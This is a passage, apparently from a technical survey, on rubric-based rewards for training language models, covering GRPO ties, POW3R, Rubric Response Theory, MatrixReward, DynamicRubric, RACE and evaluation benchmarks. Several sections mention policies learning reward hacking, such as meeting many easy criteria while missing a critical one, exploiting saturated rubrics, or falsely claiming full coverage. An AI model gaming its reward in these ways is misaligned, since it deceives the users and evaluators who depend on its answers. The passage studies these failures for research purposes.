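|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the failure being a repeated one | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Finds out what the user wants before advising | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
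| Does not hint that the user was lazy | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.2** |
| **GRPO advantage** | | **+1.4** | **0** | **0** | **−1.4** |

Replies B and C have different strengths but get the same reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. All four replies pass the criterion about laziness, so it has no effect on the advantages, though the judge still has to check it four times. Without it, the rewards would be 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages would be the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The advantages also wouldn't change if the criterion's weight were raised to 100 or if all four replies had failed it.

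Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 80% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and policy. *DRACO* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks, reports that failure rates on 21 criteria varied widely before training. The agent failed to protect secret values in 81.8% of its attempts but used a forbidden tool in only 2.8%. *DRACO* drops criteria from the reward when nearly every attempt in a group passes them.

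*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when all criteria have equal weight, several minor ones about tone or formatting can outweigh the one that matters. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), policies learn to exploit a weighted sum by meeting many easy criteria while missing a critical one.

Researchers disagree about how much the aggregation rule matters. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the weights and grouping. Neither change brought a consistent improvement, even with the correlation-aware weights from recursive rubric decomposition. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also kept the wording of the criteria fixed, but trained policies on the scores. Changing only the aggregation then shifted the point at which medical and dialogue policies got worse. Both results can be true because a policy in training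 adapts to whatever the rule rewards, which existing answers cannot do.

### POW3R: weights that follow what the policy can learn

In May 2026, a team at Scale AI introduced POW3R, which separates how important a criterion is from how useful it currently is for training. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that the policy already meets many important criteria and can't yet meet others. They also observe that the criteria on which its answers differ often don't have the largest weights. POW3R still evaluates the policy with the weights that people assigned, but during training it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how much the sampled answers differ on that criterion.

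If p is the share of sampled answers that meet a criterion, then

spread = √( p(1 − p) )

target multiplier = (1 − λ) + λ · spread / average spread in the criterion's category

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the spread counts. The spread is greatest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. Each multiplier starts at 1, moves toward its target after every pass through the training data, and has to stay within set limits. POW3R calculates a weighted sum for each category of criteria with the adjusted weights, then averages the categories.

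Suppose a category has two criteria with equal weights, and four of eight answers meet the first while seven meet the second. The spreads are 0.50 and 0.33. With λ at 0.5, the target multipliers are 1.10 and 0.90, so the first criterion counts for more in training. This makes sense if the policy has nearly mastered the second criterion, but less sense if the second is a safety requirement and the one failing answer is dangerous, because POW3R then reduces the penalty for that answer.

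POW3R is also still a weighted sum, so it can't break every tie. Replies B and C in the table would still score the same because the criteria that distinguish them have equal weights and equal pass rates.

Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with the usual weighted sum on three base models and two datasets, one of which included images. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons. It raised both the average rubric score and the share of answers that met every required criterion, and it reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. Yazdani and colleagues later tested it on four other datasets and found that it scored 0.9 points higher than the weighted sum.

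### Rubric Response Theory: criteria as test questions

Exams have the same problem with ties. Two students may each answer six questions correctly, although one solved harder questions. Test designers handle this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right and wrong. In September 2026, Yazdani and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, applied it to rubrics in a method called Rubric Response Theory, which treats criteria as the questions and sampled answers as the students.

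Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. For an answer of quality z,

P(answer meets criterion j) = Φ( aⱼ(z − bⱼ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together:

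reward = the z that maximizes [ sum of log P(each verdict, given z) − z²/2 ]

The last term expresses a prior assumption that most answers are close to average and keeps the estimate finite when an answer meets every criterion.

Suppose the criterion about asking before advising has a discrimination of 2 and the other two have 1. The difficulty is −1 for the criterion about laziness and 0 for the other two. The four replies in the table then score as follows.

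| Reply | Weighted sum | Rubric Response Theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.52 |

Reply C now beats reply B because it meets the criterion that better separates good replies from poor ones. The calculation does not use the original weights.

A small neural network estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so it can handle rubrics it has never seen. After every training step, it adjusts its estimates to fit the latest verdicts, since criteria become easier as the policy improves. Estimating discrimination made little difference to how well the method predicted verdicts, with a score of 79.5% compared with 79.4% when every criterion had a discrimination of 1. Difficulty alone separated 83% of the pairs with equal numbers of passes on a medical dataset, and 39% on a science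 one.

#### Judging fewer criteria

The same estimates show which criteria are worth checking. The information that a verdict gives about an answer of quality z is

information = a² · φ(u)² / ( P(1 − P) ), with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the normal density. With a discrimination of 1, a criterion that the answer has a 50% chance of meeting gives 0.64 units of information, and one that it has a 98% chance of meeting gives 0.12. The method picks the criterion that should be most informative about the whole group, has the judge check it, re-estimates the answers' quality and then picks the next one. Adaptive exams choose their questions in the same way.

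Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets with GPT-5.5 as the judge. When the judge checked every criterion, their policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum, and 0.8 points more than one trained with POW3R. When the judge checked only the most informative half, their policy came within 0.1 points of the weighted-sum policy trained with every criterion checked. Checking a random half lowered the weighted-sum policy's result by 2.3 points. On the medical and science datasets, judging half the criteria almost halved the number of judge requests and shortened each training step by 24–29%.

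The gain in quality did not carry over to other policies. Rubric Response Theory scored 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B, with one training run per condition. Reducing the amount of judging by using half the criteria therefore looks like the more useful result, although the team trained this way only on Qwen3.5-4B.

The method also produced shorter answers than the weighted sum for all three policies. On Qwen3.5-2B, median length grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under the weighted sum, while the policies met about the same share of criteria. The weighted sum apparently encouraged a lot of text that didn't help meet the criteria.

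Rubric Response Theory assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality, so that a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. But some rubrics contain criteria that conflict, such as "gives a concrete study plan" and "finds out what the user wants before advising", and a single scale can't represent a good answer that deliberately meets only one. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs. A criterion can also matter a great deal to people but be a weak indicator of how good the rest of the answer is.

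### MatrixReward: comparing answers on every criterion

Yes-or-no verdicts produce ties partly because they are so coarse. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, published in October, have the judge compare every pair of answers on each criterion instead. In a group of G answers, each answer's result on a criterion is its win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / (G − 1)

The win rates form a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. A criterion gets a high weight if its win rates vary a lot and don't resemble those of other criteria:

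weight from the matrix ∝ standard deviation · sum of (1 − correlation with each other criterion)

The method mixes these weights with the importance weights that the rubric generator assigned, in proportions that it calculates for each group.

The last step replaces the weighted sum with distances. The method imagines an ideal answer with the best result that any answer achieved on each criterion, and a worst answer with the lowest result on each. Then

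reward = distance to worst / (distance to ideal + distance to worst)

Suppose two criteria have equal weights, and the best observed result on each is 1 and the worst is 0. An answer with results of 0.9 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.57, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.60, although their averages are the same. The formula favors the balanced answer in this case, as PERM's harmonic mean would. When the average is below 0.5, it favors the uneven answer instead: results of 0.1 and 0.7 get 0.43, while 0.4 on both gets 0.40. The formula therefore separates answers with equal averages, but it doesn't always penalize a serious weakness.

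Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, each with three to five generated criteria. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Reward during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| POW3R | 53.0 |
| Separate scores, weighted sum | 54.8 |
| Separate scores, MatrixReward's formula | 57.9 |
| Pairwise win rates, weighted average | 59.8 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one request per pair | 62.2 |
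| MatrixReward | 63.0 |

Both parts of the method helped. With separate scores, the new formula did 3.1 points better than the weighted sum. Replacing those scores with pairwise comparisons added another 5.2. The full version needs many comparisons, 112 per prompt for eight answers and four criteria. Asking about all the criteria in one request reduces that to 28 and lowers performance by only 0.8 points.

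The lead may come partly from how the method was evaluated. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both supplied the reward and judged the benchmarks, so a policy that learned to produce responses that this model scores highly would do well on both. About two-thirds of the gain over the weighted sum came from AlpacaEval 2 alone, where the score rose from 63.9 to 85.4. The gains on WildBench and WritingBench were under two points.

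POW3R did worse than the plain weighted sum here, although it had done better in two other teams' experiments. Those experiments measured how fully answers met their rubrics, whereas these benchmarks measure overall quality. POW3R also had little to redistribute, because each prompt had only three to five criteria.

Developers also can't tell from win rates whether the policy is improving, because the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are. They have to test for improvement separately.

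### Updating the criteria as the policy improves

Once every answer meets every criterion, changing the weights doesn't help. Chen, Han and colleagues call this rubric saturation and warn that the reward then becomes noise, which a policy can exploit. The remedy is to write new criteria during training. The generators in *CARMO* and DeepSeek's reward model did not keep learning as the policy changed.

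*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy. The differences can reveal new strengths or flaws that the rubric doesn't cover.

#### DynamicRubric: criteria for the current answers

In July 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat presented *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*. In their method, a generator writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for each group of sampled answers, and a fixed judge applies them. Training alternates between updating the generator on the policy's latest answers and updating the policy, keeping the other frozen each time.

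The paper justifies this with a short calculation. Let αᵢ be the probability that the policy gives answer i, relative to the other sampled answers, and Eᵢ that answer's score. The expected score is the sum of αᵢEᵢ. Moving a small amount of probability ε from answer j to answer i therefore changes it by

ε · (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

The gap between two answers' scores is the extra reward the policy gets for producing one instead of the other. If the gap is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if the gap has the wrong sign, it learns to prefer the worse answer.

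The generator earns a reward for criteria that split the answers:

discriminability = sum of w · p(1 − p) / sum of w

where p is again the share of answers that meet a criterion and w is its weight. The three criteria in the table of exam replies would earn 0.20. Dropping the one about laziness, which all four replies meet, would raise that to the maximum of 0.25.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this reward. Swapping every yes and no would leave the reward unchanged, even though the best answer would then score lowest. A criterion such as "uses an exclamation mark" can also split a group in half without measuring anything useful.

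The second part of the generator's reward therefore uses anchor answers, a separate list of answers to the same prompt with a known ranking. The generator doesn't see them when it writes the criteria. The judge then applies the criteria to the anchors, and the generator earns more if their scores follow the known order:

anchor reward = sum over pairs i < j of log σ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / ( (j − i) · 2^(i−1) )

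Here S is a score, a lower index means a better anchor, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With three anchors, the comparison between the first and second gets full weight, and the other two get half. The formula gives most weight to the top of the list and to neighboring answers, where mistakes are easiest to make.

The team reports that its 8-billion-parameter generator judged preferences more accurately than an untrained 32-billion-parameter generator. Policies trained with it did better on open-ended writing than policies trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model or with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter generator. They also improved on mathematics, coding and science questions. Generators that kept learning gave the policy better supervision than outdated ones.

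#### RACE: updating the rubric only when it fails

Alternating updates on a fixed schedule can waste effort, because some rubrics still work well when their update is due, while others stopped working long before. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RACE, which updates the policy and the generator according to how informative the scores are.

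A single Qwen3-8B model plays both roles. In the policy phase, it writes one rubric for each prompt, without seeing any answers, and then eight answers. A small frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the rubric and gives each answer one overall score. A program then decides what to do with each group:

- If the scores differ enough, the group trains the policy.
- If both the scores and the texts are nearly alike, RACE discards the group, because a better rubric would have little to work with.
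- If the texts differ but the scores don't, the rubric has failed. RACE skips the group for policy training and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

When high, nearly equal scores persist across many groups, RACE switches to training the generator on the stored pairs. The generator writes eight candidate rubrics for each prompt, and every candidate earns

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

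The gap is the new rubric's score for the answer that did better under the old rubric, minus its score for the other answer. Suppose the old scores were 0.84 and 0.80. A new rubric that scores the same answers 0.80 and 0.78 earns 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. A rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum of 1, and one that puts the second answer ahead by 0.05 or more earns −1. Training returns to the policy once the generator stops improving.

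Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared policies trained for 500 updates with several kinds of reward. The closest competing method was EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. The first column of figures shows the policy's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. The second shows how accurately the reward picks the best answers on RewardBench 2.

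| Reward during training | Policy's average score | Reward's accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2, a scalar reward model | 63.5 | 86.4 |
| Rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 26.2 |
| Rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 36.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |

RACE produced the best policy, 2.0 points ahead of the one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 9.5 ahead of the one trained with the scalar reward model. The scalar model was by far the most accurate on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy, which is further evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone. The rubric methods' accuracies are low partly because the small judge applies the criteria poorly. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, RACE's rubrics reached 65.7%.

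These eight benchmarks have answers that a program can check, while rubrics are mainly meant for tasks where that isn't possible. The other methods' results also come from earlier reports. The comparison doesn't include the policy's score before training, so it's impossible to tell whether the scalar model damaged the policy or merely failed to improve it.

New criteria were only part of RACE's advantage. Letting uninformative groups update the policy too, while still training the generator on failed rubrics, lowered the average to 70.8. This was slightly below the result with GPT-4.1's unchanging rubrics, so writing new criteria seems to help only if the policy also ignores groups with uninformative scores. Keeping the sorting but switching phases on a fixed schedule lowered the average to 71.3.

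The rubrics became more specific. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's rubric required "the correct maximum-area value", while RACE's specified 144 square units. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10% to 18% during training. But the same model writes the answers and the rubrics, so if it miscalculated the area as 140, its rubric could reward the same mistake.

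Saturation also continued. In about a quarter of the groups, all eight answers still got the same score, and in 96% of those groups that score was at least 0.8. The share of groups with identical scores stayed roughly level under RACE but rose to 44% by the end of the team's run with a fixed schedule.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) chooses criteria by comparing the answers that a policy writes with and without seeing the rubric. The comparison shows which criteria the policy can already meet, which it can meet with help, and which it still cannot meet.

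### What keeps a changing standard tied to human preferences

Updating a rubric during training can make it worse, a risk that a fixed rubric avoids even if it is poor. A generator rewarded for separating answers can drift toward differences nobody cares about. For example, if the policy's replies to the failed-exam message all become kind and attentive, the clearest remaining difference may be that some use bullet points. Chen, Han and colleagues call it an open theoretical problem to tell whether an updated rubric is a real improvement or has only overfitted to the current policy. They suggest keeping broad requirements such as factuality and safety stable and changing only the detailed checklist for each prompt.

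Fan and Yoon (2026) come close to that arrangement in *MetaRubric*. They had found that judges often give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. When GPT-5.5 deleted the required content from 1,000 medical answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time. Vague wording is one cause. A remark that guidelines differ between regions can satisfy the criterion "considers the patient's location" but not "asks for the patient's location".

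*MetaRubric* therefore revises the wording of criteria between stages of training but keeps the requirements the same. It accepts a revision only if the new wording agrees better with reference judgments on held-out cases and a check confirms that its meaning is unchanged. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a "nice-to-have" from outweighing a "must-have". On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, accuracy was 6 to 20 points higher than with GRPO and an unchanging judge. The training included several other new rewards, so that gain doesn't measure the effect of the revisions alone.

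| Method | What changes during training | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| POW3R | Weights | Human weights, with bounds on the multipliers |
| Rubric Response Theory | Estimated difficulty and discrimination | The criteria themselves stay fixed |
| DynamicRubric | Criteria and weights | Anchor answers with a known ranking |
| RACE | Criteria and weights | A frozen judge and the order of answers under the old rubric |
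| *MetaRubric* | Wording and weights | The first rubric's requirements and held-out judgments |

RACE has the weakest anchor. It stores a pair only after the old rubric has failed to separate the group clearly, yet it treats the pair's order as correct. When the two scores differ by a few hundredths, that order may reflect only the judge's inconsistency. A generator that corrects the mistake then loses reward. RACE is cheap to run because it uses no human labels, but without them nothing in the training would reveal a gradual drift from what people prefer.

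DynamicRubric's ranked answers are a better safeguard because they don't depend on its own earlier criteria. They may become less effective over time if the policy becomes much better than those answers, because a criterion can then rank them correctly but barely distinguish between the policy's new answers. MetaRubric avoids this by keeping its requirements fixed, but it can't add one that the first rubric missed.

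### What developers disclose about released models

WeChat Search, which serves tens of millions of requests a day, already uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to write its AI answers. In tests on live users, this model led to significant increases in search volume, time spent and positive user behavior compared with the previous model. These increases measure use rather than answer quality, and people may also search more when an answer leaves them unsatisfied. The tests compared two complete models, so they don't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

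Developers of general-purpose models disclose less about how their rubrics affect training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave the most detailed account in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. For tasks without checkable answers, K2 compares its own answers in pairs under three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express the company's general values, such as clarity and objectivity. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, for example by forbidding answers that open with praise or explain why they are good. Human annotators wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction.

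Kimi K2's criteria are therefore mostly fixed or written by people, although the model has some freedom in how it weighs them. The judge, however, changes during training as it keeps learning from tasks whose answers a program can check. The report prints the core and prescriptive rubrics and says they may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. It doesn't print the annotators' rubrics or measure how much the self-critique improved the model.

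The DeepSeek-V3.2 report, from December 2025, states that a generative reward model scores general tasks and that each prompt has its own rubric. It does not specify who or what writes the rubrics, whether the writer sees the answers first, how the scores are combined, or whether the reward model was trained with the method DeepSeek published in April.

The DeepSeek-V4 report of 2026 describes a larger change. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model. The policy acts as that reward model, so training improves both its judging and its answers. As in RACE, the model may overlook the same problems when judging as when answering. The report doesn't publish the rubrics or compare the resulting policy with one trained on a scalar reward model, so outsiders can't tell how much the rubrics helped.

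## 2026: are generated criteria better than fixed ones?

The most direct test is to train the same policy several times on the same prompts and change only the criteria. CARE and PereGRM both scored higher with generated criteria than with fixed ones, although language models gave the scores. Two experiments in 2026 made similar comparisons on other tasks. One found a small advantage, which depended on a single benchmark, and the other found a large advantage.

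### ARES: four rewards for the same questions

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) produced rubrics in bulk from ordinary web documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a document and wrote a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in one output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the questions and rubrics. This gave about 102,000 questions in ten domains, with an average of 11 criteria each. About a quarter of the criteria subtract points for a common mistake. In a medical example, an answer earns 10 points for naming the herpes virus HSV-1 and loses 10 points for omitting the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine.

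The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions separately with each of four rewards. The first came from a judge without a rubric, and the second from a general rubric with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The third measured similarity to the reference answer, and the fourth measured performance on the question's own rubric. The table shows the resulting policies' scores. The fourth column averages two coding tests, a math test and a knowledge test.

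| Reward during training | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Knowledge, math and coding | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 56.5 | 46.3 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 52.7 |

The question-specific rubrics have the best average, 0.9 points ahead of the general rubric. That lead comes entirely from IFEval, the instruction-following test. On the other six tests, the general rubric is ahead by half a point, and all four rewards are within 0.7 points of each other. The IFEval result makes sense because each IFEval prompt has its own requirements, such as a length or a keyword, which a general rubric can't list. *OpenRubrics* also found that generated rubrics helped most with precise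 instructions.

In *ARES*, question-specific rubrics did worst on HealthBench. They gained 6.4 points over continued pretraining on the same documents, while training with a judge that had no rubric gained 9.4. Gunjal and colleagues, however, found that generated rubrics beat both a judge without a rubric and one with a reference answer. The training prompts may explain the disagreement. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own prompts, whereas a language model wrote the *ARES* questions from documents, and only 14% of them are medical.

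The reference-answer reward led by four points on HealthBench but failed badly on IFEval. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong reference answer already contains the facts, risks and cautious advice that a good health answer needs. Rewarding resemblance to one answer does little to make a model follow instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The experiment used only one small base model, so differences of a point or less may not hold elsewhere.

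### ActReview: a rubric for each weakness in a paper

*ActReview* found a much larger advantage. Its policy names a weakness in a scientific paper and suggests a revision. GPT-5.4 writes a rubric for each weakness after reading several attempts the policy made before reinforcement learning, a reference written by a person, and another written by GPT-5.4. The rubric lists hard constraints and weighted requirements, and an output that breaks a hard constraint scores zero.

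The team compared this reward with a fixed rubric for the whole task and with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

| Training | Weakness: accuracy | Weakness: overall | Suggestion: usefulness for revision | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Then GRPO, judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
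| Then GRPO, rubric for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The specific rubrics beat the fixed one by 8.5 to 13.5 points. The fixed rubric also did worse than using no rubric, and on three of the four measures it left the policy slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. In *ARES*, the general rubric beat the judge without a rubric by more than two points. A fixed rubric can help or harm, depending on the task and the rubric's content.

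The specific rubrics were also based on more information. GPT-5.4 wrote them using two reference answers and examples of the policy's typical mistakes, so the comparison measures the value of that information as well as the value of tailoring. GPT-5.4 also applied most of the rubrics during training and scored the outcome, which favors a policy that has learned to produce answers that GPT-5.4 rates highly.

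People judged only the final policy, comparing it with other systems. On 200 examples, they preferred its revision suggestions to GPT-5.1's 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. For technical accuracy, the figure was 51.3%, almost even. These results support the final policy, but they don't show whether the fixed rubric would have done as well with human readers.

### AdaRubric: experts rate the rubrics themselves

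A team can also skip training and ask experts to assess the criteria. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) did this for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as finding something on a website or calling a series of software tools. Five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5.

| Rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic: helpfulness, safety, fluency | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
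| Handwritten template for the domain | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Generated | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Written by experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The generated rubrics came close to the experts' own but sometimes missed specialized requirements, such as handling a CAPTCHA (a test websites use to block bots) or a limit on how often an agent may call a service.

The generic rubric is a weak baseline because its criteria suit a chat assistant and barely measure whether an agent called the right tool. The handwritten template is a fairer comparison, and it closes most of the gap between the generic rubric and generated criteria in both completeness and scoring. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, scores correlated with human rankings at 0.51 under the generic rubric, 0.65 under the template and 0.72 under generated criteria. Agents that Ding trained on preference pairs from each kind of score completed 19.1%,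 22.4% and 24.0% of the tasks, respectively.

The results depend on more than the criteria. A judge that applied the generic dimensions step by step, with as many calls as the full method, reached a correlation of 0.68, higher than the template's. The full method, which adds confidence weights and a filter, reached 0.79.

*AdaRubric* also writes one rubric for each type of task and reuses it, which cuts the cost of rubric generation by more than 95%. This makes its rubrics closer to fixed rubrics written by a model than to rubrics written for each prompt. Its results are good evidence for choosing criteria that fit the task, and they suggest that a language model can choose them. They provide little evidence about whether every prompt needs its own criteria.

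### Missing, wrong and misapplied criteria

A rubric can produce a bad score because it leaves out a requirement that matters, because it includes one that doesn't belong, or because the judge misapplies sound criteria. In the failed-exam example, the rubric might leave out finding out what the user wants, or it might require a promise of success. Even with a good rubric, the judge might credit the study plan for including a question that isn't there.

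*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that helps to tell these faults apart. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and a human-written rubric for each prompt. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six items. Each judge chose between the answers without a rubric, with its own rubric, and with the human one. The figures are accuracies in percent.

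| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The seven judges in the study scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. The gap was almost as large for the strongest models. Even RM-R1, which was trained to write rubrics, scored only 44.6%.

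Without a rubric, several judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the team selected the pairs. The team looked for prompts with unstated requirements, pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and cases where judges' reasoning went wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how judges do when appearances mislead them. The gap between human and generated rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

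#### What the generated rubrics left out

Five methods for generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. A long list didn't guarantee coverage, since one method averaged 13 criteria per prompt and still missed 60% of the human ones.

Writing more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric. A requirement missing from a model's first few rubrics seems unlikely to appear in later ones.

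Generated rubrics hurt accuracy most on safety prompts. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on these prompts was 25% with generated rubrics and 91% with human rubrics, which specify when a model should refuse. Only about 80 of the pairs concern safety, but that is enough to detect a difference this large.

#### What they wrongly included

Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh a label for the whole group. Their annotators listed only essential requirements, so an unmatched criterion may be reasonable but minor. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a less strict test, scoring the same answers with generated and expert rubrics and checking whether both sets of scores rank the answers alike.

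Ratings of strictness and necessity give a better estimate of how many criteria are bad. Among the generated criteria, 13.7% were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. The difference is modest, but one such criterion can reverse a verdict.

In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this and state what it supports. The generated rubric requires full coverage, as well as particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. It therefore favors an answer that falsely claims to handle everything over one that admits its limits.

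In another example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total wins. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate instead of guessing. This verdict is more debatable, since some users would be happy with an estimate that states its assumption, and a human rubric also reflects its writer's view of what matters.

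#### What the judges misapplied

With human rubrics, the judges still chose the wrong answer in 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of these pairs are probably ambiguous, but Zhang and colleagues also found clear mistakes. One rubric required a complete function that the user could paste into a program. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, a real professional quarterback and a screenplay format were both essential. The judge noted that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then picked the one that met more items on the list.

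In both mistakes, the judge treated a binding requirement as one consideration among several. A program could prevent this by enforcing hard constraints outside the judge, as *ActReview* does by giving no reward to an output that breaks one. This works only if the judge detects the violation, as it did in both cases.

### C2: a judge that can reject the rubric

If generated rubrics are often poor, a judge might do better by ignoring some of them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first measured how much bad rubrics lower a judge's accuracy. They took 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, and had two 8-billion-parameter models write five rubrics for each pair. GPT-5 graded the rubrics on how well they captured the prompt's intent and separated the better answer from the worse one. The figures are percent accuracies of judges trained from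 the same two models.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Low-rated | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| High-rated | 58.5 | 74.7 |

A random rubric made almost no difference on average, but individual rubrics had large effects in both directions. A low-rated rubric lowered each judge's score by more than ten points. As in DeepSeek's pilot, selecting the rubrics required knowing the right verdict, so the results for high-rated rubrics show what good criteria could achieve rather than what a generator can deliver.

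#### Learning from helpful and misleading rubrics

C2 trains a generator and a judge, using only preference pairs. A base model first judges each pair without a rubric, which gives a margin:

margin = log P(correct verdict) − log P(wrong verdict)

The same model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again under each one. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is below both. The team keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair.

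Suppose the listening reply is the preferred one, and without a rubric the model gives it a 60% chance of being the better reply, a margin of 0.41. With a rubric about finding out what the user wants, the chance rises to 80% and the margin to 1.39, so the rubric is helpful. With a rubric about promising success, the chance falls to 30% and the margin to −0.85, so that rubric is misleading. A rubric that lowers the chance to 55% is neither helpful nor misleading, because it reduces the margin but the verdict is still right.

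The generator learns by DPO to prefer helpful rubrics to misleading ones. The judge learns by GRPO, with separate rewards for using the right format, reaching the right verdict, and correctly labeling the rubric as helpful or misleading. When scoring new answers, the judge labels the rubric before giving a verdict. If the label is "misleading", the system discards the verdict and runs the judge again without the rubric.

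These labels don't distinguish a bad criterion from a good one that the base model applied badly. If the model misreads "finds out what the user wants" and shifts toward the study plan, the rubric goes into the training data labeled as misleading. This may help that particular judge, which is better off without criteria it can't apply, but it also teaches the generator to avoid them.

#### Results and the cost of doubt

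The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. The comparison judge learned from the same preference pairs without rubrics.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
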